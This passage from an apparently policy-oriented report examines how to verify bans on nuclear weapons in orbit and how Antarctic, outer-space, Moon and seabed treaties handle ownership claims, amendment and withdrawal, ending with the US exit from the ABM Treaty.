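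The detector must also exclude neutrons from other sources, mainly the atmosphere and the inspector itself. To do this, it counts only neutrons that bounce off the first layer and hit the second. A computer uses the energy lost in the first collision and the time taken to reach the second layer to calculate the angle at which a neutron from directly above should have bounced. If the measured angle does not match, it rejects the neutron. The inspector is below the suspect whenever the proton flux peaks, so neutrons from the weapon arrive from above and those from the atmosphere arrive from below.

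Very few neutrons survive all this. The expected count after t hours is

N = (S × t) × (A / 4πd²) × ε × L,

where S is the number of neutrons the weapon emits per hour, A is the area of the detector (0.09 square metres), d is the distance, ε is the share of arriving neutrons that the detector accepts (0.54 percent) and L is the share of time in which it is not busy rejecting charged particles (77 percent). At 4 kilometres about seven neutrons an hour reach the detector, and it counts one roughly every day and a half. After 7.2 days the expected count is five, which gives a 99 percent chance of recording at least one.

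The time needed is proportional to the square of the distance, so ten such inspectors would need about 15 hours at 4 kilometres and about one hour at 1 kilometre. Danagoulian chose 4 kilometres because satellites have come that close without causing a serious political crisis. The Russian satellite Luch Olymp passed within 4 kilometres of a commercial Intelsat satellite in 2022, and Russian observers recorded American satellites within 10 kilometres of five Russian ones between 2016 and 2018.

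The 99 percent figure is the chance of detecting a weapon that is present. Danagoulian gives no rate of false alarms, and his method is sensitive to them because it treats a single neutron as a detection. In his simulations, the filters removed all the background he modelled. If a real detector let through an average of one stray neutron a week, it would wrongly flag a harmless satellite in about 63 percent of week-long inspections. The ordinary metal in a harmless satellite would also release some neutrons under the same bombardment, from the same direction as a weapon's, and he does not estimate how many. An inspector could reduce the problem by moving closer. At 1 kilometre, a weapon would produce about 80 counts in the same week, which would be much harder to confuse with a few stray neutrons.

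The owner of a warhead could also shield it, a possibility the study leaves to later research, though the shielding might produce gamma rays that would reveal the warhead. More fundamentally, the method relies on energetic protons in the belt. A warhead orbiting well below the densest part would meet fewer of them and take longer to find. A simple fission bomb without a heavy uranium case would also be a smaller target. Danagoulian presents the work as a feasibility study, and nobody has built the detector. Porteous writes that the technical obstacles of the 1960s "no longer exist", which is too strong if the best published method for a passive search still needs a week at 4 kilometres in a simulation.

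### The Geneva dialogue of May 2026

In May 2026 three policy institutes brought together officials and outside experts in Geneva to discuss how states might verify the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026) summarises the discussion without attributing remarks. Few people work on this problem. The Secure World Foundation (2026), another of the hosts, lists Porteous among the report's contributors, and two foundations that paid for the meeting also supported Danagoulian's study.

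Most participants thought reopening the treaty was politically unrealistic, and few believed states would negotiate a separate verification protocol. They saw more promise in agreeing on common interpretations of the existing text, or in building customary law, which forms when states consistently act in a certain way and accept it as an obligation. For example, if several governments announced inspections in advance, kept to safe distances and published the results, others might come to accept such inspections as lawful.

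The participants also considered who should do the checking. A few states have the radars and telescopes to follow satellites closely, but a rival can dismiss their findings, as Russia has dismissed American intelligence. An international organisation would be more credible, though the participants doubted that governments would accept one. The most popular option combined national, commercial and international tracking data, perhaps through the UN's space office. This would make it easier to agree on where a satellite is and how it behaves, but would not reveal what it contains. Some participants therefore wanted to give neutral countries the sensors, or at least the data from them, so that those countries could reach their own conclusions about a payload.

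The choice of sensor depends largely on whether the satellite's owner cooperates. In one proposal, a satellite sends X-rays through the inspected satellite to a third on the far side. All three have to stay in a straight line, which is practical only if the inspected satellite doesn't maneuver. A gamma-ray spectrometer only detects radiation, so a single inspector could use one without the owner's help. Approaching an unwilling country's satellite could still start a crisis, although some participants thought announcing the inspection publicly and involving several countries would reduce the risk.

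The inspector must also distinguish a weapon from a lawful power source. Several participants said that existing and emerging methods can do this if the sensor has enough resolution, the distance is short enough and shielding does not block the signal. A gamma-ray spectrometer works well for this because each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at its own energies. The nuclear batteries on many space probes run on plutonium-238, whereas bombs use plutonium-239 or highly enriched uranium. A reactor that has been running contains fission products, which a stored warhead lacks.

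A reactor that its owner has not yet switched on is harder to tell from a bomb, since it may contain the same highly enriched uranium and few fission products. Counting neutrons would not settle the question, because protons in the radiation belts would also release neutrons from the reactor's uranium. The most practical answer is for the owner to declare the reactor before launch. Porteous proposes compulsory notice for all spacecraft with nuclear power or propulsion, and the Geneva participants wanted the companies that build these systems to be open about their work. An inspector who found uranium on an undeclared satellite would then have a much better reason for suspicion.

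Many participants thought that verification would be most useful as a deterrent, since a government that expects others to discover its warhead may decide not to launch it. They cited the American Vela satellites, which monitored for nuclear explosions from more than 100,000 kilometres up after the test ban of 1963. A warhead in orbit would be harder to detect than an explosion, which is visible from far away, because satellites would have to be inspected one at a time at close range. Deterrence would also depend on how other governments responded to a discovery, and the participants urged them to decide that beforehand. The UN General Assembly called for "effective verification measures" in 2024, as Cardellini Leipertz notes, but left the details open.

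### Few, fixed and free of secrets

Antarctica is well suited to inspection because its stations are few and fixed, and most contain little that is secret. The treaty requires states to share their scientific results, so a foreign observer usually sees what the host government has already promised to publish. Moon bases would also be fixed and, at least at first, few. The safety rules would be a small burden on an honest owner, but how much that owner wanted to keep secret would depend on what it did there.

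Orbit, by contrast, holds too many objects for inspectors to visit them all. One of Kennedy's advisers thought that 100 to 500 objects in orbit would be a reason to worry. Porteous counts more than 48,600 tracked objects today, though many are debris. If each inspection took a week, one of Danagoulian's inspectors could examine at most 52 satellites a year, even if it spent no time or fuel travelling between them. Governments would have to use tracking data to choose a few suspects, and the most suspicious satellites are likely to be military ones whose owners least want them inspected.

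States have sometimes solved inspection problems by changing what they ban. In 1961 the United States and Britain wanted 20 on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the Soviet Union would allow only three. They ended the deadlock in 1963 by leaving out underground tests, the ones that required inspectors, and finished the treaty in ten days. States narrowed the seabed ban to large nuclear installations for similar reasons.

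Governments can also use verification as an excuse. Gleason recounts that the Reagan administration blamed verification for the lack of progress on limiting anti-satellite weapons in the 1980s, but mainly worried that such limits might also restrict its planned missile interceptors in space, so better sensors would not have changed its position.

The launch site is probably the easiest place to inspect for nuclear weapons bound for orbit. Launch sites are few and fixed, and an inspector next to a satellite could do in minutes what might take a week from 4 kilometres away. President Eisenhower asked for such checks in 1960, and the Geneva participants listed them again in 2026. The obstacle is again the secrecy of spy satellites. Porteous suggests borrowing from cryptography to design a test that would reveal only whether a satellite contained a warhead. If the test worked and rivals could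 trust the equipment, governments would have less reason to keep inspectors away from the launch pad.

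## Ownership: frozen claims, non-appropriation and common heritage

Inspection makes it more likely that other governments will catch a state breaking a weapons ban, while ownership rules affect whether the state wants to break it, since states mostly arm to take or hold something valuable. The Argentine party at Hope Bay fired its machine gun in 1952 because Argentina and Britain both claimed the land. Bruhns and Haqq-Misra (2016) write in *A Pragmatic Approach to Sovereignty on Mars* that the Outer Space Treaty banned territorial claims partly because such claims could have led states to militarize space and made their conflicts worse.

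Forbidding ownership does not remove every reason to fight. If two states want the same ice and neither may own the ground, they still have to settle who digs there, whereas neighbours with an agreed border have one less thing to dispute. How well a ban on ownership prevents conflict therefore depends a good deal on what the treaty puts in its place.

The Antarctic Treaty freezes claims. States that had claimed land before 1959 keep their claims but cannot improve them, and the treaty does not settle whose claims are valid. Under the Outer Space Treaty's principle of non-appropriation, no state may claim territory. The Moon Agreement adds the principle of common heritage, which also requires states to manage resources together and share the benefits.

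If a state found metal in Antarctica, the discovery would not strengthen its claim to the land. If it found metal on an asteroid, it could not claim the ground, and lawyers disagree about whether it could keep the metal. Under common heritage, it would have to share the benefits with other countries on terms set by an international regime.

### Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty

The twelve governments that met in Washington in 1959 held incompatible positions on sovereignty in Antarctica. Seven claimed territory there. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised no claims but reserved the right to make their own, while Belgium, Japan and South Africa claimed nothing.

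Article IV lets each state keep its position on territorial claims. Under its first paragraph, signing the treaty does not renounce an existing claim, so Australia could join without giving up its own. Signing also does not weaken a state's "basis of claim", meaning the exploration or other activity on which it might found a claim. This protected the two superpowers, and according to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2020), the United States and Russia still maintain a basis of claim. Nor does signing affect a state's view of anyone else's claim, so Japan could accept the same text as Australia without recognizing Australia's claim.

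The second paragraph of Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty does more to keep the peace than the first. Nothing a state does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can support or undermine a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Before 1959, a British hut on the Antarctic Peninsula was evidence for Britain's title, so Argentina had a reason to obstruct it. After the treaty took effect, a new hut had no bearing on either country's claim. Argentina, Britain and Chile, which had failed for years to agree on a boundary, only had to agree that building huts and evicting rivals would no longer help their claims.

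The freeze lasts only "while the present Treaty is in force", according to the text published by the United Nations. A government that expects the treaty to end someday may therefore still want stations in the right places, because a long presence could help it in any later negotiation.

Claims also survive in national law, where private parties can invoke them in court. Bruhns and Haqq-Misra describe a case that began in 2004, when Humane Society International sued a Japanese company, Kyodo Senpaku, for killing minke whales in waters off Antarctica that Australia claims and had declared a whale sanctuary. Japan did not recognise the claim. The Australian courts at first declined the case, partly because they could not enforce a judgment and partly to avoid a conflict with Japan, but eventually ruled that the company had broken Australian law. Australia did not enforce the ruling, which would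 probably have required sending armed officers to arrest a Japanese crew in waters that most governments do not regard as Australian.

In a separate case in 2014, the International Court of Justice halted the Japanese hunt. It found that the programme was not genuinely for scientific research, so it did not have to decide who owned the waters. The freeze survived because Australia chose not to press its claim. It has also never faced a dispute over minerals, because the parties later banned mining.

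### What Article II of the Outer Space Treaty leaves open

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids "national appropriation" of outer space and celestial bodies, whether by claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation" or in any other way. Even a century of occupation would give a state no title to a crater. *The Outer Space Treaty at 50* (The Space Review, 2017) notes that the UN General Assembly had already adopted the principle in a declaration of December 1963.

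The article does not define "appropriation" or mention resources. A state that digs up a tonne of ice and sells it has arguably appropriated part of the Moon. Those who disagree usually compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but a crew owns the fish it catches. State practice gives some support to this view, because the United States and the Soviet Union both treated the lunar samples they brought back as their own, and other governments did not object. But those samples were a few hundred kilograms of rock for laboratories, which is a limited precedent for an industry. Mining also differs from fishing because a mineral deposit does not move or replenish itself, so a mine occupies one site until the deposit is used up.

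Some libertarian writers argue that the word "national" leaves companies free to claim land. This argument is poor because a deed to a crater is worth little unless a government enforces it against trespassers, and a government that did so would be acting as the sovereign there. The drafting history also counts against it. The Soviet Union wanted to allow only states to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow private business too. They compromised in Article VI, which permits companies to operate but makes each state responsible for authorising and supervising its own. Sandler (2025) writes in *Governing Outer Space* that the treaty does not mention private actors, but Article VI refers to "non-governmental entities".

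### Common heritage and the Moon Agreement

The idea of common heritage entered UN politics through the seabed. On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador, warned a committee of the General Assembly that the countries with the best technology might soon divide up the ocean floor and put weapons on it. He proposed that states reserve the deep seabed for peaceful purposes and treat it as the "common heritage of mankind", with the proceeds going first to poor countries. He presented the weapons ban and the sharing of wealth as parts of one plan, but the General Assembly separated them. In December 1970 it approved the Seabed Arms Control Treaty and, ten days later, a declaration that the deep seabed was common heritage.

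The Moon Agreement again combines rules on weapons and ownership in one treaty. Article 3 of the UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979) repeats the Outer Space Treaty's ban on military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres, and adds a ban on "any threat or use of force or any other hostile act" on the Moon. It also prohibits states from using the Moon to threaten the Earth or spacecraft, and from placing or using weapons of mass destruction on the Moon.

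The agreement's wider geographical scope matters more. Its rules apply only within the solar system, where they cover every body except the Earth, as well as orbits around those bodies and flight paths to them. A party therefore may not test even a conventional weapon in orbit around Mars. The agreement does not cover Earth orbit, so it would not have restricted the military satellites that both superpowers were flying in 1979.

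Article 11 of the Moon Agreement declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind and bans national claims, as the Outer Space Treaty does. It also closes the gap that the libertarians hoped to use, by barring any state, company, organisation or person from owning the surface, the subsurface or "natural resources in place". The words "in place" suggest that someone may own resources after removing them. Under Article 6, states may keep the samples they collect and use lunar materials to support scientific missions.

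The parties promise to set up an international regime for commercial mining "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". The regime is supposed to develop the resources safely, manage them rationally and share the benefits fairly. It must give special consideration to both developing countries and countries that helped explore the Moon when dividing the benefits. Article 11 doesn't specify how large anyone's share would be, who would run the regime or how it would vote, so a company thinking of investing in 1980 could not have known what it would owe. The article contains no explicit ban on mining before the regime exists, although any mining would have to be compatible with the regime's purposes.

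This uncertainty made the agreement easy for opponents in the United States to criticize. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025), a report from a left-wing British think tank, credits the L5 Society with keeping the United States out of the agreement in 1980. The society was a group of enthusiasts and entrepreneurs who wanted to build space colonies. Its founder, Keith Henson, attacked the existing space treaties in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Doug Bandow of the Cato Institute likened the common heritage principle to a plot by "largely socialist dictatorships" to make the West hand over its wealth.

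Common Wealth says that the other spacefaring nations then refused to ratify in response to the American decision. That seems unlikely for the Soviet Union, which also never signed and probably wouldn't have followed the lead of American space entrepreneurs. The Soviet refusal is also a problem for Bandow's theory, because the leading socialist dictatorship did not want common heritage on the Moon. LegaCarta's *Agreement governing the Activities of States on the Moon* attributes both countries' refusal mainly to the common heritage clause. The society's campaign may well have influenced American opinion, but both governments had enough reason to stay out without it.

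### Who joined and who left

The agreement needed five ratifications to enter into force, and Austria provided the fifth in June 1984, after Chile, the Netherlands, the Philippines and Uruguay. The depositary's list, the United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*, shows that a new member then joined about every two or three years, among them Australia, Mexico, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Belgium. Armenia was the latest, in 2018. France, Guatemala, India and Romania signed but never ratified. Of the countries on the list, only India has landed its own spacecraft on the Moon.

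Saudi Arabia joined the Moon Agreement in 2012, gave notice of withdrawal on 5 January 2023, and ceased to be a party a year later. No state had previously withdrawn from any of the five UN space treaties, according to McGill University's *The Moon Agreement*. The Saudi government gave no official reason. Finnigan (2023) points to the strict rules on resources in Article 11 and notes that, six months before giving notice, Saudi Arabia had signed the Artemis Accords, an American set of principles that allows mining. Listner, in *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia’s withdrawal from the Moon Agreement*, also links the decision to the Accords and to the country's plans for a space industry.

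The timing fits this explanation, but signing the Accords did not force Saudi Arabia to leave the Moon Agreement. Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty* lists Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands as countries that had also signed the Accords while belonging to the Agreement, and all three have stayed. Saudi officials may simply have wanted to reassure investors.

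The Moon Agreement appears to have 17 parties in 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon*, an official list, gives 18 because it includes Colombia, with a ratification dated March 2024. This is probably a filing error. Colombia never signed the agreement, so it would have had to accede rather than ratify. The declaration attached to the entry concerns an orbit around the Earth, which the agreement does not cover. Germany and France objected to a Colombian declaration, and the UK government's *Treaty Action Bulletin* (2025) records their objections under the Outer Space Treaty.

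### Did it fail over weapons or over resources?

The evidence strongly suggests that the Moon Agreement's resource rules, rather than its weapons rules, kept states from joining. The United States and the Soviet Union had already accepted most of Article 3 in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, and the additions would have restricted them little, since neither had forces in orbit around the Moon. France, the only signatory to attach a declaration about the weapons rules, raised no objection and said only that the ban on force restated the UN Charter.

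The objections to Article 11 were much stronger, and Bruhns and Haqq-Misra distinguish two. Governments disliked the idea of a powerful central authority. Several had felt the same way about Antarctica, where Argentina, Australia, Chile and France accepted a secretariat only for minor administrative work. Spacefaring states also objected to sharing the returns from technology they alone had paid for. Both objections would have applied without Article 3.

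The Seabed Arms Control Treaty is a useful comparison because it does not specify who owns the seabed. The United States, Russia and China all joined it but stayed out of the Moon Agreement, which combines a weapons ban with a plan for sharing resources. Other differences between the treaties could explain part of this, but the resource clauses seem to have kept the most important countries from joining the Moon Agreement's weapons ban.

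Even so, no major power proposed Article 3 as a separate treaty. Governments had no urgent reason to do so in 1979, when nobody was preparing to return to the Moon. They might find a stronger weapons ban harder to accept now. As Sandler notes, Russian and Chinese proposals for arms control in space have not produced a binding treaty either, although they do not depend on common heritage.

### Seabed mining

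States tried to turn common heritage into a working system for the deep seabed. Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, puts minerals beyond national jurisdiction under an International Seabed Authority, which would license miners and run its own mining business, the Enterprise. Under the original plan, the Enterprise would have been at least as large as any competitor, and the Authority would have passed fees and profits on to developing countries. Private miners would have had to make their technology available on commercial terms. The United States and other industrial countries rejected this plan.

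In 1994 governments adopted a second agreement that rewrote Part XI. It dropped the compulsory transfer of technology and the limits on production, required the Enterprise to begin through joint ventures on commercial terms, and gave the largest economies more power over the Authority's decisions. Most industrial states then joined the convention. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate never approved it or the convention.

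By then demand for the minerals had fallen and the Cold War was over, as Bruhns and Haqq-Misra point out, so the argument mattered less, which may have made a compromise easier. The fall in demand also meant that the new system had no profits to divide, and the Authority was still negotiating its rules for commercial mining more than thirty years later.

Governments have since regained interest in the nickel and cobalt on the Pacific floor. On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining licences and permits, including for areas beyond national jurisdiction, under a 1980 American law. Within days, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company applied for a permit. The head of the Authority and the Chinese government objected that no country may license such mining on its own. The United States replies, in effect, that it never joined the convention and is not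 bound by Part XI. The 1980 law expressly disclaims any sovereignty over the seabed and regulates only people and companies under American jurisdiction.

The 1994 agreement shows that common heritage can attract industrial states if they get more control and have to share less. The American licences show that a common heritage regime can do little to stop a capable state outside it once the resource seems worth taking. Seabed minerals took decades to reach that point, but resources in space could reach it much sooner after an intelligence explosion. The dispute has so far been confined to legal arguments, and the United States has not left the Seabed Arms Control Treaty over it, perhaps because that treaty never dealt with ownership.

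### National laws and the Artemis Accords

The United States used the same legal method in space in 2015, when it passed a law that gives Americans the right to own, use and sell resources they recover there. The law states that the country does not thereby claim any celestial body. Luxembourg passed a law on space resources in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. In April 2020 President Trump went further with an executive order stating that the United States does not view outer space as a global commons. Later that year NASA gave contracts to the Japanese company ispace and its subsidiary in Luxembourg to collect lunar soil and sell it to the agency. NASA wanted to create an example of a lawful sale and did not need the soil itself. Some lawyers now cite the contracts as evidence that customary international law allows mining.

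Eight countries, including the United States, signed the Artemis Accords in October 2020. The Accords are a political commitment, not a treaty. Portugal became the 60th signatory in January 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026), and the notice *Oman signed the Artemis Accords* (2026) records the 61st signature two weeks later. The Accords now have more than three times as many signatories as the Moon Agreement has parties, but this overstates their relative support because a political declaration is much easier to sign than a treaty is to ratify.

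The Accords' signatories take a side on the question Article II leaves open by affirming that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The Accords also introduce safety zones, areas around an operation where another party's activity could cause harmful interference. The operator announces the zone, and others are expected to coordinate with the operator before entering. The zone should be no larger than the operation requires and should end when the operation does.

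China and Russia have not signed the Accords, and Cutie, Aravindan and Norlen (2023) report in *One Small Step* that both have declared their opposition to them. The two countries are planning their own base, the International Lunar Research Station. Like the United States, they are interested in the area around the lunar south pole, where some permanently shadowed crater floors contain ice. Crews could drink the water or split it to make rocket fuel. Cutie and colleagues give an estimate of $10 million for a cubic metre of lunar ice, though this price is notional until there are buyers on the Moon. They warn that competition for such deposits could in the worst case escalate into military conflict.

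### Do safety zones keep the peace?

Supporters of the Artemis Accords can argue that safety zones address a real hazard. The Moon has no air to slow the dust that a landing rocket throws up, so a careless landing could damage distant equipment. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty already requires states to consult before activities that might cause harmful interference, and states can use published safety zones to judge when they need to. The Accords also repeat the ban on territorial claims and the right of free access. A government has less reason to want the land if its companies may keep what they dig up.

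Bruhns and Haqq-Misra would allow more than this. They think restricting sovereignty may cause as many problems as allowing it. They propose that settlers on Mars hold exclusive economic rights, but not sovereignty, over plots no larger than they can reasonably use. Temporary tribunals drawn from the other colonies would settle disputes. The proposal omits a strong central authority and compulsory sharing because Bruhns and Haqq-Misra concluded from the seabed and Moon treaties that states would reject both.

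Critics think such arrangements amount to claims under another name. The Stimson Center argues that extraction implies ownership, which Article II forbids, and that nobody could adjudicate if American and Chinese operations overlapped. It also doubts that rules can keep order when rivals have not accepted them, remarking that "it doesn't work if only your friends stop at red lights". A 2011 law bars NASA from most cooperation with China, so the agency that would coordinate American zones can hardly discuss them with the country most likely to dispute them. Common Wealth also objects that the Accords move a common resource into private hands, and that NASA pressured other states by making cooperation in the Artemis programme conditional on signing.

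The critics' general argument against extraction is weaker than their argument against safety zones. Even the Moon Agreement seems to accept that a miner can own ice after removing it. But a safety zone can act as a border if the resource is small. Suppose a company mines one end of the only large ice deposit in a crater and announces a zone that covers the rest. Nobody else can then use the crater, even though it hasn't been claimed. A fair test would be whether a rival that gave notice and took reasonable precautions could start digging at the other end. If the operator would turn the rival away, the zone would be a way of holding territory "by means of use or occupation" rather than a safety measure.

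Some officials already see the zones this way. In a July 2025 directive on lunar reactors, NASA's acting administrator, Sean Duffy, warned that the first country to build one could declare a keep-out zone and hamper the American programme. If each side expects the other to use zones to exclude it, each has a reason to arrive first and perhaps to bring guards.

Article 9 of the Moon Agreement has a better rule for this problem than the Accords do. A state may use only the area its station needs, must report the station's location and purpose to the UN Secretary-General, and must not block others' access to any part of the Moon. These terms don't involve sharing profits, so the spacefaring states could adopt them separately. Cutie and colleagues similarly suggest that states register the place, time and type of each operation in advance, and take disputes to arbitration or an international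 court. Sandler suggests regular conferences of the parties to the Outer Space Treaty, which could agree on what "appropriation" means without amending the text.

None of this looks likely soon. At the UN space committee's legal meeting in April 2026, one delegation, apparently the American one, said that states "do not need further legally binding agreements" on the fundamental issues, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Outer Space*. The committee decides everything by consensus, and its members disagree even about vocabulary. The Secure World Foundation reports that in February 2026 the United States rejected the term "developing countries" in favour of "countries in special situations", and that delegates then failed to agree on a substitute.

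## How long a ban lasts, how it grows and how states leave it

If the United States will not negotiate new space treaties, governments will have to rely on the old ones, so it matters how easily a party can leave them. None of the four treaties has an end date. A party can leave the Outer Space Treaty, the Seabed Treaty or the Moon Agreement within a year, but leaving the Antarctic Treaty would take several years and other states' help.

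### Notice and reasons

A party can leave the Outer Space Treaty by writing to the American, British and Russian governments, which keep the treaty's official records. The withdrawal takes effect one year after they receive the letter. Article XVI, as printed in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, does not require the party to give a reason. The Moon Agreement has the same notice period, and Saudi Arabia left it in January 2024 after giving notice.

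The Seabed Treaty requires only three months' notice, but the departing state must describe to the other parties and the UN Security Council the "extraordinary events" that it considers to have endangered its supreme interests. The English text in East Germany's official law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), leaves that judgement to the state itself, so no other government can legally reject the explanation, though a weak one would still embarrass the state.

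These notice periods give less protection than they seem to, because neither treaty stops a party from preparing to leave. Under McNamara's reading of Article IV, a state could finish a nuclear-armed satellite, give notice and launch it a year later without breaking the Outer Space Treaty. Other governments would have twelve months to bargain or build something of their own.

The Antarctic Treaty has no such exit. Under Article XII (National Archives of Australia copy), the voting states can amend the treaty at any time if all of them agree and ratify the change. Since 1991, thirty years after the treaty took effect, any one of them has also been able to call a review conference. The conference can approve an amendment by a majority of the parties present, as long as that includes a majority of the voting states. All the voting states must then ratify it. If they haven't done so within two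 years, any party may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years after the notice.

A government that wanted to put missiles in Antarctica would therefore have to persuade a majority to approve some amendment, then wait for that amendment to fail to be ratified. Leaving this way would take at least four years, and the other parties would see it happening. A voting state could block the amendment by refusing to ratify it, but it could not form the majority alone. General treaty law might offer another way out, for example after a serious breach by another party. No state has left the treaty.

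Article XII is harsher on the parties without a vote. Once all the voting states ratify an amendment, any other party that does not ratify it within two years is deemed to have withdrawn. By contrast, amendments to the Outer Space and Seabed treaties take effect once a majority of parties accepts them, but only for the states that have accepted. If 60 of the Outer Space Treaty's 118 parties adopted a ban on all weapons in orbit, the United States, Russia and China could ignore it and remain members in good standing.

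### What can happen in 2048

Neither the Antarctic Treaty nor the ban on mining in Antarctica expires in 2048, though many people believe that one of them does. In that year, a voting state may first ask for a conference to review the Madrid Protocol, the 1991 environmental agreement that contains the mining ban. The Conversation's *In 30 years the Antarctic Treaty becomes modifiable* (2018) shows how the mistake arises, because its headline attaches the date to the Antarctic Treaty, which has been open to amendment since 1961.

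A single sentence in Article 7 of the Protocol prohibits any activity relating to minerals except scientific research. According to the University of Oregon's text of *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, this mining ban continues unless a binding set of rules on mining is in force to replace it. Any proposal to change the ban at a review conference must include those rules, so the conference could not simply delete it. The proposal would need the support of a majority of the parties, including three-quarters of the states that had a vote in 1991. To take effect, it would then need ratification by three-quarters of the current voting states and by every state that had a vote in 1991.

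Any of the 29 current voting states can keep the ban in place until 2048 by refusing to change it, and after that any of the 26 that were voting states in 1991 still can. The requirement that three-quarters of voting states ratify a change adds nothing, because all 26 must ratify it and they make up about 90 percent of the 29.

The more important change in 2048 is a new way to leave the Protocol. If a conference adopts an amendment to the mining ban that does not enter into force within three years, any party may give notice and leave two years later. Twenty of the original 26 states, as part of a majority of all the parties, could therefore give every party this right to leave, even if the other six opposed the amendment. A state that left this way would still be bound by the Antarctic Treaty, including its ban on military activity.

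The voting states have tried to correct the misconception that the ban has an "expiry date". They passed a resolution on it in 2016, as the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016) explains, and warned against it again in their Helsinki Declaration of 2023. Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* criticizes the diplomats who make these statements for not stressing that the ban can also be lifted. The criticism is fair, though the procedure lets any of 26 governments block this.

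### How the Antarctic system grew

Article IX of the Antarctic Treaty required the parties to meet in Canberra within two months of the treaty's entry into force and "at suitable intervals" after that. At these meetings the parties may recommend measures on peaceful use, research, inspection and wildlife, which take effect once every state entitled to take part has approved them. The parties have used this process to add subjects that the negotiators of 1959 had barely considered, without amending the treaty.

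In 1964 the parties to the Antarctic Treaty adopted measures to protect the region's animals and plants. Separate conventions followed on seals in 1972 and on marine life in 1980, and the 1980 convention now governs fishing in the Southern Ocean. *The Antarctic Treaty System*, an introduction to these agreements, also lists a minerals convention, concluded in Wellington in 1988, which no state ratified.

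The minerals convention took six years to negotiate and would have allowed mining under strict controls. It could enter into force only if all seven states with territorial claims joined. On 22 May 1989 the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign, and France took up his call for a complete ban that August. Governments then negotiated a replacement in just under a year, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*. The replacement entered into force on 14 January 1998, after the last of the 26 voting states ratified it in December 1997.

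Several provisions of the Protocol help inspectors who look for weapons, although it adds no new rules about weapons. Observers may now see a station's environmental records as well as the station itself, and inspection reports become public after governments have discussed them. Any state that wants a vote at the meetings must first join the Protocol. Either side can take a dispute about mining to a binding tribunal without the other's consent, which the Antarctic Treaty does not allow for a dispute about a military base. The parties excluded only the frozen territorial claims from the tribunal's powers.

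They also found a faster way to make small changes. A measure to amend the Protocol's annex on wildlife takes effect a year after the meeting that adopts it, unless a voting state objects or asks for more time. Governments don't each have to send formal approval, so an inattentive one cannot hold up the rest. (The same annex ordered every dog off the continent by April 1994.)

The Outer Space Treaty did not set up regular meetings of its parties. The UN space committee meets every year, but its members are not the same states as the treaty's parties. Governments have taken most proposals on space weapons to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which also works by consensus. When Russia and China submitted a revised draft treaty there in 2014, the American official Frank Rose objected that it had "no effective verification regime" and did not cover ground-based anti-satellite weapons,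 according to NTI. Both objections were reasonable, but the Outer Space Treaty's parties had no regular meeting where officials could work on them year after year, as the Antarctic parties did with wildlife.

### Consensus

Australia could stop the minerals convention because the other governments needed its agreement. The need for everyone's agreement also protects the military ban. If most voting states decided that a missile warning radar was a peaceful use of Antarctica, any one of the others could prevent a meeting from adopting that view.

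It also stops the parties from responding to new problems. At Hiroshima in May 2026, objections from China and Russia were enough to block special protection for emperor penguins. A proposal to define "military base" more precisely, or to require states to disclose who uses their satellite dishes, would face the same obstacle, and the states with the most to disclose would have the strongest motive to object.

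A veto over amendments probably suits a weapons ban at first, because the parties start with the rule they want and the veto preserves it. It becomes less suitable as technology changes, because it can also block updates. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 avoids much of this problem by banning "any measures of a military nature", which needs no amendment when someone invents a new weapon. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bans particular weapons from orbit, so it needs updating more, but its parties have no regular meeting at which to do this.

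### The exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States has already left one treaty that banned weapons in space. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles to two sites each, later reduced to one. The reasoning was that if neither side could shoot down the other's missiles, neither would need to build more of them to get through. Article V also prohibited missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The ban on space-based defences was preventive, since neither country had an interceptor in orbit.

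The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was of unlimited duration. A party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests, a condition also found in the Seabed Treaty. For most of the treaty's life, the United States gave up little by complying, because missile defences worked badly and were easy to overwhelm. By the late 1990s American engineers were testing interceptors that destroyed a warhead by hitting it, and North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan. A defence against a few missiles began to look possible and useful.

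President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. Two days later, construction crews broke ground on interceptor silos in Alaska.

Russia called the decision a mistake but did not claim it was unlawful. On 14 June it abandoned START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. NTI notes that on 27 June China and Russia gave the Conference on Disarmament a working paper on a treaty against weapons in space. Supporters of the withdrawal pointed out that the arms race its critics predicted did not follow at once, and that Washington and Moscow had agreed in May to reduce their deployed warheads. Critics can point to Poseidon and the other weapons that President Putin later presented as an answer to American defences. The withdrawal can't explain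 all of these weapons, since Putin had other reasons to want new ones, but it gave him a public justification.

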